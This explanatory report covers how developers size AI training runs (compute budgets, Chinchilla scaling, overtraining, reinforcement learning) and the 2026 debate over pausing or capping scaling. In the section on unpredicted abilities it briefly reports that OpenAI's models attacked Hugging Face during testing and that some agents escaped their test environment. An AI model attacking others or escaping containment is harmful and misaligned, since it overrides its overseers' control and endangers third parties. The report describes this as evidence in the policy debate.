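# How much to train an AI system, and who decides when to stop scaling data and compute

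## What is being decided when training is scaled or stopped

Training scope is the amount of data and computing power that a developer uses to train an AI system, and the kinds of data and ability that the training covers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI decide it anew for every large model. Developers have mostly increased it for more than a decade. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that computing power per model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Even the people who build the models disagree about whether that growth should continue and who may stop it.

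### How training works

A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time as the model processes data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, which software first splits into words or pieces of words called tokens.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Researchers track progress with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the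 token that came next. For example, a probability of one in two gives an error of 0.69, and one in ten gives 2.30.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own program code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A much later model, at about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Small differences in this loss go with very large differences in what a model can do.

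Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this stage as teaching. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he lists solving science problems, writing code, and behaving as a helpful and harmless assistant among the things a model learns there. Pachocki describes RL as one of several ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

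The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop scaling. If Pachocki is right, limiting pretraining limits the source of most new abilities. If RL adds abilities of its own, a developer can get much stronger models without scaling pretraining further. Under either account, models can change a good deal while pretraining barely improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, though it has since fallen about seven times faster. During the slow period, OpenAI released its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pachocki grants that this kind of reasoning drastically raises ability without lowering the loss.

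### How much data and compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single arithmetic step on a chip. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can perform in a second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that rate, a single A100 performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week, also written as 1.9e20.

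As a rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6e24 FLOP. For architectures that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rule counts only the parameters used. A developer could use the same compute to train a smaller model on more text or a larger model on less. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from the number of parameters and tokens, help developers choose.

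Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also uses compute. By the same rule, each token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what it needs in training. A single answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but answering hundreds of millions of users takes a significant amount. Inference overtakes training once the model in the example has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the eventual gap for widely used systems at several orders of magnitude.

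Developers also use inference compute to make models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how models now generate intermediate steps before answering, with particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. So a model can improve after its training has ended if its developer lets it run longer on each question.

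There is no agreed rule for which computation counts as training. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, leaving out the test runs before it and the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on smaller, more specialised data) after it. The European Union's AI Act counts all the computation used to improve a model before release, including what is used to generate artificial training data.

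Heim and Koessler argued for the narrower count, which covers only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining and fine-tuning used little compute by comparison. In their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually came to about 1 per cent of pretraining compute, and to about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Those percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026, because Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Even in 2024, the small share of compute understated the effect of such techniques. Heim and Koessler cite findings that they can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

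Developers of closed models seldom publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of such figures, puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 2e25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at about 5e26. GPT-4's training would keep 10,000 A100 chips busy for ten and a half weeks at top speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below that speed. Grok 4's figure is 25 times as large, which over 28 months is growth of almost exactly four times a year, in line with Heim and Koessler's trend. No public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026 (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) had turned up by early October of that year.

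Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that algorithmic progress in language models has been equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. Effective compute adjusts for this progress, so it can be used to compare training runs from different years. If the nine-month rate held between GPT-4 and Grok 4, the gap between them is roughly 200 times in effective compute, rather than 25 times in raw compute. This estimate is rough because it rests on two uncertain numbers, but it shows why a developer that kept its compute constant would still expect to build better models each year.

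### Which data and which abilities

A developer also chooses whether to train a general-purpose model, which Bengio and colleagues define as one that performs a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, or a narrow one that does a single kind of work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow. It is trained on protein sequences and structures, and no amount of that data would enable it to draft a contract. A developer can also choose something in between, such as training a general model without papers on how to make a virus more dangerous.

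This choice is coarse for a general model because developers don't select its abilities one by one. Pretraining has a single target, predicting the next token, and abilities appear along the way, sometimes abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic right until training compute reached about 2e22 FLOP, when accuracy rose well above chance. Some researchers argue that the underlying improvement is smooth and only looks abrupt because the scoring methods give no credit for nearly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about, such as whether a sum is right or whether a self-driving car crashes.

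A smooth loss curve seems of little help to someone planning a training run if nobody knows which point on it brings a usable or dangerous ability. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. With a general model, it is therefore hard to choose the size of the run and the resulting abilities separately. A company that decides on a larger run also accepts abilities it could not have listed beforehand. A narrow model carries much less of that uncertainty but lacks the breadth that most customers pay for.

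### Four decisions that people call stopping

A developer can stop a training run before it finishes. Engineers save copies of the parameters at intervals, so the run can resume from the last copy, and the developer mainly loses time on an expensive cluster. The reason for stopping usually comes from the run itself, such as a training loss that has stopped falling or a test in which the partly trained model behaves badly.

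A developer that declines the next larger training run is making a decision about a model that does not exist yet. The decision can be final, or it can postpone the run, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Press accounts were imprecise about what had stopped. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* refers in one place to a delayed release and in another to pretraining delayed by at least six weeks. These are different measures, since a company can withhold a finished model from the public while training its successor. Anthropic's smaller research runs continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

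To pause a whole programme, a developer would also have to halt those smaller runs and RL on its existing models. OpenAI paused part of its programme in September 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". During any such pause, a developer can keep running models already on the market and give them more inference compute.

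No single company can impose a cap on every developer. Such a cap requires a measure, a limit, and a way to hold every developer to it. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits on loss and other measurements. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather have the law block the training of models past certain levels of capability, unless safety has improved to match, than cap compute.

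Confusing these decisions with one another can make people seem inconsistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and announces that Anthropic has put off its next run. These positions are compatible because he rejects a halt to the whole field, while his company has delayed only one run. He favors pacing the field, which means slowing development on purpose so that safeguards can keep up.

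### The question in December 2026

The question is current because the heads of two leading developers have asked for limits. Amodei published his essay on 30 November 2026, and within hours Altman and Brockman published their own proposal to limit how capable AI may become relative to people.

There are four competing views on where training should stop. The most expansive is that developers should keep scaling for as long as chips, power, data and money allow. A more commercial view is that they should stop when more compute would no longer earn back its cost. Supporters of pacing would let training grow only as fast as the safeguards around it. Others want a fixed ceiling on training or capability that no developer may exceed until a later decision lifts it.

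## How developers choose the size of a training run

All four views concern the size of a training run, which developers already work out before every large run. Developers start with the chips they can get, calculate how much compute those chips provide, and divide that compute between parameters and data.

### The compute budget

The compute budget is the number of chips, multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the cluster reaches in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s. In an essay on how long AI infrastructure takes to build, Epoch AI uses 30 per cent as an example of the share a cluster reaches. At that share, a thousand H100s need about 39 days to perform 1e24 FLOP.

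A developer can often rent that many chips within days, but frontier runs depend on orders placed months or years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, and that building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. Researchers planning a frontier run therefore have little room to raise the budget, and mostly plan how to spend it.

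The rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei co-wrote before co-founding Anthropic.

### Parameters or data

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. They found that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the best number of tokens as C<sup>0.27</sup>, so the best model for ten times the compute is about 5.4 times as large but trains on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's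 Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

A second DeepMind team overturned this advice two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. The smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of the text, and the largest used up the budget before they had processed enough text. Models between these extremes reached the lowest loss. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many of each.

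To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher. In another test collection, it did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks. The team acknowledges that this is a single comparison at large scale, but the result was lopsided enough to change how developers trained their models.

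Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and Kaplan's to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the parameters as a run goes on. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of the same length for every model, which made shorter runs look less effective than they could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of its parameter counts. These make up a large share of a tiny model and almost none of a big one, so leaving them out distorts a trend fitted to small models. When Pearce and Song trained five very small models, the exponent for parameters was 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them. Changing the schedule made much less difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal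 Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reproduces Kaplan's law, by copying his team's batch size, schedule and way of counting the last layer.

### The loss formula and its correction

Hoffmann's team summed up its results in a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of real training runs.

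| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants come from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The original constants gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the original team's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. The mismatch arose because the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and because the original paper rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a typical run. The corrected formula gives a ratio of about 20.

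Other checks have also supported the ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper could be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent, but all three give about 20 tokens per parameter. The best ratio can still vary with the model and the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data lowered it, so developers fit their own constants on their own data.

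The formula also becomes less reliable the further a developer extrapolates from the runs used to fit it, and frontier developers usually need to predict distant runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement in which the two penalties interact. On one set of runs, its error for models larger than those used in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but on the most distant runs the two formulas were almost equally inaccurate.

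### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has 1e24 FLOP and wants 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N<sup>2</sup>. Dividing 1e24 by 120 and taking the square root gives N ≈ 91 billion parameters. D is 20 times that, about 1.8 trillion tokens.

With the corrected constants, the model-size penalty is 0.074 and the data penalty is 0.068, which gives a loss of 1.96. (This loss isn't comparable with the OpenAI figures in the previous section, because those came from different text.) Minimising the formula without assuming a ratio gives 96 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter.

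The split between model size and training tokens can be far from optimal with little effect on loss. A model half the optimal size, trained on twice as many tokens, has a predicted loss only 0.005 higher. Most developers choose a split far from the optimum.

### Why developers train smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla optimum counts only the cost of training. Serving a model costs about 2N operations per token, so a model with fewer parameters is cheaper every time someone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fix the loss they want and look for the model that minimises training and serving compute together:

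6ND + 2N × (tokens served)

In the worked example, the developer could halve the model to 46 billion parameters. To reach the same loss of 1.96, the smaller model would need about 4.8 trillion training tokens, which raises the training compute by 31 per cent. Serving each token would then take half as much compute. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 3.4 trillion served tokens, which takes less than a year at ten billion tokens a day.

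This estimate probably makes the smaller model look slightly better than it is. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted to runs at ordinary ratios. They also assume a developer can forecast demand before training starts, which is difficult when a model's popularity depends on what rivals release.

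Engineers call this practice overtraining, and it is now normal for small models. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected 257 models whose developers had reported both parameter and token counts. The median for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters was 1,040 tokens per parameter, about 52 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 to 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget.

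Reasoning models add to the incentive to overtrain. A developer that lets a model attempt each question many times and picks the best answer pays the serving cost for every attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates the training and answering budgets together and finds that heavy overtraining is the better choice under those conditions.

### How much text a run needs

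Larger budgets need more text, and overtraining multiplies the amount. The table applies C ≈ 6ND to three budgets, first at the Chinchilla ratio and then at 1,000 tokens per parameter.

| Compute (FLOP) | Model at 20 to 1 | Text at 20 to 1 | Model at 1,000 to 1 | Text at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 13 billion | 13 trillion |
| 2e25 (GPT-4, estimated) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 58 billion | 58 trillion |
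| 5e26 (Grok 4, estimated) | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 290 billion | 290 trillion |

A run with Grok 4's compute would need nearly three times as much text as Llama 3 at the lower ratio and about 19 times as much at the higher one. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the compute-optimal amount of text doubles every year. According to Huang and colleagues, high-quality text already limits pretraining more than compute does, and even the whole web grows far more slowly than compute. Copyright disputes also make it uncertain whether developers can use some of the existing text.

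One way round this is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla formula to repeated data, and Huang and colleagues have since extended their version. It replaces D with an effective number of tokens:

D<sub>eff</sub> = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e<sup>−(R−1)/R\*</sup>)]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes through them, and R\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The first pass counts in full and each later pass counts for less. In Huang's fit, R\* is about 14.6 when a model has 100 unique tokens per parameter. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text, and the total can't exceed 15.6 however many passes are made. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, R\* falls to about 7, four passes are worth 3.4, and the maximum is about 8.

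So a few repeats are a good substitute for new text, but dozens are mostly a waste of compute. However, the largest model in Huang's experiments had only 778 million parameters, and none trained for more than four passes over the data, so the values for large models and many repeats are extrapolations.

Developers can also have a model write new training text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or cleaner versions of web pages. Generating this text with a model the same size as the one being trained adds about a third to the compute needed for each training token. The main objection is usually that the text can repeat the model's mistakes, so synthetic data is most dependable where software can check the result, for example by running a program or verifying a sum. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, lists better synthetic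 data among the bottlenecks that companies are working on before they train even larger models.

### How long a run should last

A developer could also get more out of its budget by running the same chips for longer. This stops being worthwhile once a later start would give a better result. Starting a run commits the developer to the chips and algorithms available at the time, so waiting lets it use better ones, though it leaves less time for training.

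Suppose a model must be ready on a fixed date, and progress in chips and algorithms raises the value of a day's training at a continuous rate of r per year. A run of T years then yields effective compute proportional to T × e<sup>−rT</sup>, which is highest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, so r = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months, which has a wide confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain.

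Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster to maintain that growth.

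Developers normally choose the length of a run before it starts because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A common schedule raises the rate quickly at the start and then lowers it along a smooth curve, so the model makes large changes early and small corrections late. Hoffmann and colleagues got the lowest final loss when the schedule was about as long as the run. When they picked the best run for each amount of compute, every run they picked was in the last 15 per cent of its schedule. A developer that stops halfway therefore gets a worse model than one that planned a run of half the length. Continuing past the end doesn't work well either, because the learning rate has already fallen to a small fraction of its peak.

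Some newer learning-rate schedules make this choice less binding. Huang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for most of each run and lowered it only at the end. They could save a copy partway through, lower the rate from there, and get a finished model from a shorter run. A frontier developer using this method could stop early for a safety reason and still get a finished model, though it would need to train briefly past the stopping point while lowering the rate.

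Engineers watch several signals that might end a run early, mainly the loss, which they compare with a forecast from smaller runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest, so a lasting gap between the loss and the forecast suggests a fault in the data or the code. After a sudden jump in loss, engineers usually go back to the last saved copy of the model. When a model repeats its data, they also check whether loss on unseen text has started to rise while training loss keeps falling, which means the model is memorising. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), describes rules that halt training or move the compute elsewhere when the gain from another step falls below a threshold set by the budget.

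### Compute for experiments and reinforcement learning

Developers cannot give all their chips to one pretraining run. They need some to serve users and some for experiments, in which researchers test algorithms and data on small models before committing to a large one. According to one estimate reported by Transformer, 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute goes to inference.

A company can make its largest run grow faster than its total compute by giving that run a larger share, but only for a while. Epoch AI estimated from mid-2025 figures that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If a company's compute grows at that rate and its largest run grows fivefold a year, the run's share more than doubles annually, so a share of 10 per cent would rise to over half in two years. Epoch AI expected developers to be able to continue this for one or two more years, and warned that leaving less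 compute for experiments would slow the discovery of better algorithms.

RL competes for the same chips, and the compute it needs depends on how many tasks the model attempts, how many times it attempts each one, and how long the attempts are. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter. If the 91-billion-parameter model from the worked example made 64 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, RL would take about 4.7e22 FLOP, just under 5 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. With ten times as many tasks, it would use nearly half as much compute as pretraining. In practice, RL takes a larger share of chip time than of compute, because chips run less efficiently when a model generates tokens one at a time.

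RL has no rule as widely accepted as 20 tokens per parameter. The gains depend on which tasks the developer has and how well it can score the answers. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expects returns to become log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in compute gives the same improvement. If so, raising RL from 0.5 to 5 per cent of the pretraining budget adds little to total spending, but the next improvement of the same size would require raising it to 50 per cent. This is roughly what happened in 2025. Transformer reports that RL for reasoning at first gave gains comparable to those of larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost, but that its costs soon approached those of pretraining. Epoch AI's researchers thought that this growth in RL could not last much more than another year.

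Where a developer should spend the next FLOP also depends on the ability it wants the model to have. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores of thousands of models after RL and other later training to estimate what the best of them achieve for a given amount of pretraining compute. At 1e24 FLOP, the budget of the worked example, the estimate is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Models that had only been through pretraining were already close to the best scores on tests of knowledge, but well below them on mathematics and following instructions.

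The mathematics scores that developers could reach with the same pretraining compute also kept rising over time, while scores on four of the six tests barely changed. The study mixes RL with other kinds of later training, so it can't show how much compute to use for RL alone. But it suggests that a developer who wants better mathematics should put more into later training, while one who wants broader knowledge will probably need more pretraining.

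### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI faced this trade-off in 2025. Each major GPT model had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed around 1e27 FLOP. In February, the company released GPT-4.5, which had a large pretraining run but disappointed many users. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

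The shortage of chips is probably a large part of the explanation. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". The share may have been even higher, because at the speed and 30 per cent utilisation in the first example, the run would need about 430,000 H100s for 90 days. That would have left OpenAI with few chips for its users or for experiments, and few single sites could have held a run of that size.

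OpenAI was under pressure to release something better than its rivals' models, and with RL it could improve a smaller model's reasoning in months, without waiting another year for new data centres. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve to ChatGPT's users. The estimate for GPT-5 comes from outside the company and covers only pretraining, so a large amount of RL could narrow the gap in total training compute.

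One forecaster didn't expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. The company may have returned to larger runs sooner than he expected, or found better ways to use the compute it had.

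## The case for scaling as far as resources allow

On the most expansive view, the only limits a developer should accept on scaling are shortages of chips, power, data and money. A shortage of chips probably held back GPT-5's pretraining, for example. Supporters cite the record of large-scale methods, the abilities that nobody can predict, the people who would benefit from better AI sooner, and the danger of letting another country take the lead. Most of the prominent people who argued this way in 2026 made the weaker claim that nobody should make developers stop, and few said that developers should train as much as they can.

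### The bitter lesson

The classic statement of the technical argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges.

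Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Knowledge that researchers build in by hand helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as more computation becomes available. This implies that a developer today will probably gain more from a bigger run of a general method than from years of clever work on a smaller one.

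However, Sutton compares methods over decades and doesn't address how much a company should spend on its next run. The falling price of computation can even be a reason to wait, which is why Epoch AI's estimate of the best run length came out at months rather than years. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that compute plus general methods keeps winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate and score as many games as its chips allow, but plenty of useful work can't be scored this way.

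### Abilities that nobody predicted

Nobody can predict a model's future abilities from its loss curve. Supporters of scaling therefore conclude that a developer who stops early gives up gains it could not have predicted, and that the only way to discover them is to train the model.

If developers can't predict a model's useful abilities, they can't predict its dangerous ones either. Supporters of scaling can answer that a developer can train a model, test it and then decide whether to release it. That answer has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* reports that some of the agents had escaped their test environment.

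### What a year's delay costs

If AI will eventually cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it means some people die or stay poor who would otherwise have benefited. Supporters of caution reply that a delay can also prevent a disaster. These harms and benefits of delay can be compared with simple arithmetic.

Let p be the chance of losing everything at stake if development goes ahead now, q the chance after a year's delay, and d the share of the value that the delay costs. Going ahead is worth 1 − p, and waiting is worth (1 − d)(1 − q). Waiting is better when

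p − q > d(1 − p)/(1 − d)

A year's delay that loses 1 per cent of the value is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least roughly one percentage point. The table shows how low the risk would have to fall within the year for waiting to break even.

| Risk now | If a year's delay costs 1% | If it costs 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | Cannot break even |
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 7.7% |
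| 20% | 19.2% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 48.7% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should not accept a year's delay even if it removed the risk entirely, because the benefit would at best equal the harm of waiting. If they put the risk at 50 per cent, they should accept the delay for even a very small reduction in risk. Two people can therefore agree about who would be harmed by delay and still disagree about whether to wait, simply because their estimates of the risk differ.

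A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it. At a loss of 1 per cent a year, Anthropic's six-week postponement would lose about 0.12 per cent of the value at stake, and would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. Even that figure assumes that postponing one company's run delays the whole world's benefits by the same six weeks.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

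The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the harm of delay in detail. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it isn't safe either. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily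 on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

The more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time is

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

where p<sub>0</sub> is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

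| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when it achieves a lot, so the best wait is longest when progress is moderate. The results can also change greatly with the assumptions. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years when Bostrom values each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before.

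The death rate in Bostrom's model matters even more for short delays. A constant rate of 1/40 gives an average remaining life of 40 years, but it means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. In reality, about 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, because most people are young or middle-aged. The formula depends on the death rate at the time of launch, so the current rate is a better guide for waits of a few years. At a rate of 1 per cent, which leaves some room for the people now alive to grow older, the wait of 8.1 months in the table becomes 8.6 years. At a starting risk of 5 per cent and the same rate of safety progress, the formula still gives immediate launch as the best choice. Bostrom's model is a good argument against long delays when the risk is small, but it makes moderate risks look more acceptable than they should.

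Bostrom also considers a version in which the most useful safety work happens once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then at 25 per cent a year for one more year, and slowly after that. The best pause is often 0.3 or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. The recommended length therefore follows almost directly from a guess about how safety research will go.

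Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment. Applied to training, this is close to the case for scaling. It depends on developers being able to hold a very capable system safely while they study it, because in his model an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. He concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch.

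He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, or move the work to less scrupulous developers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that abilities jump when it ends. But he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

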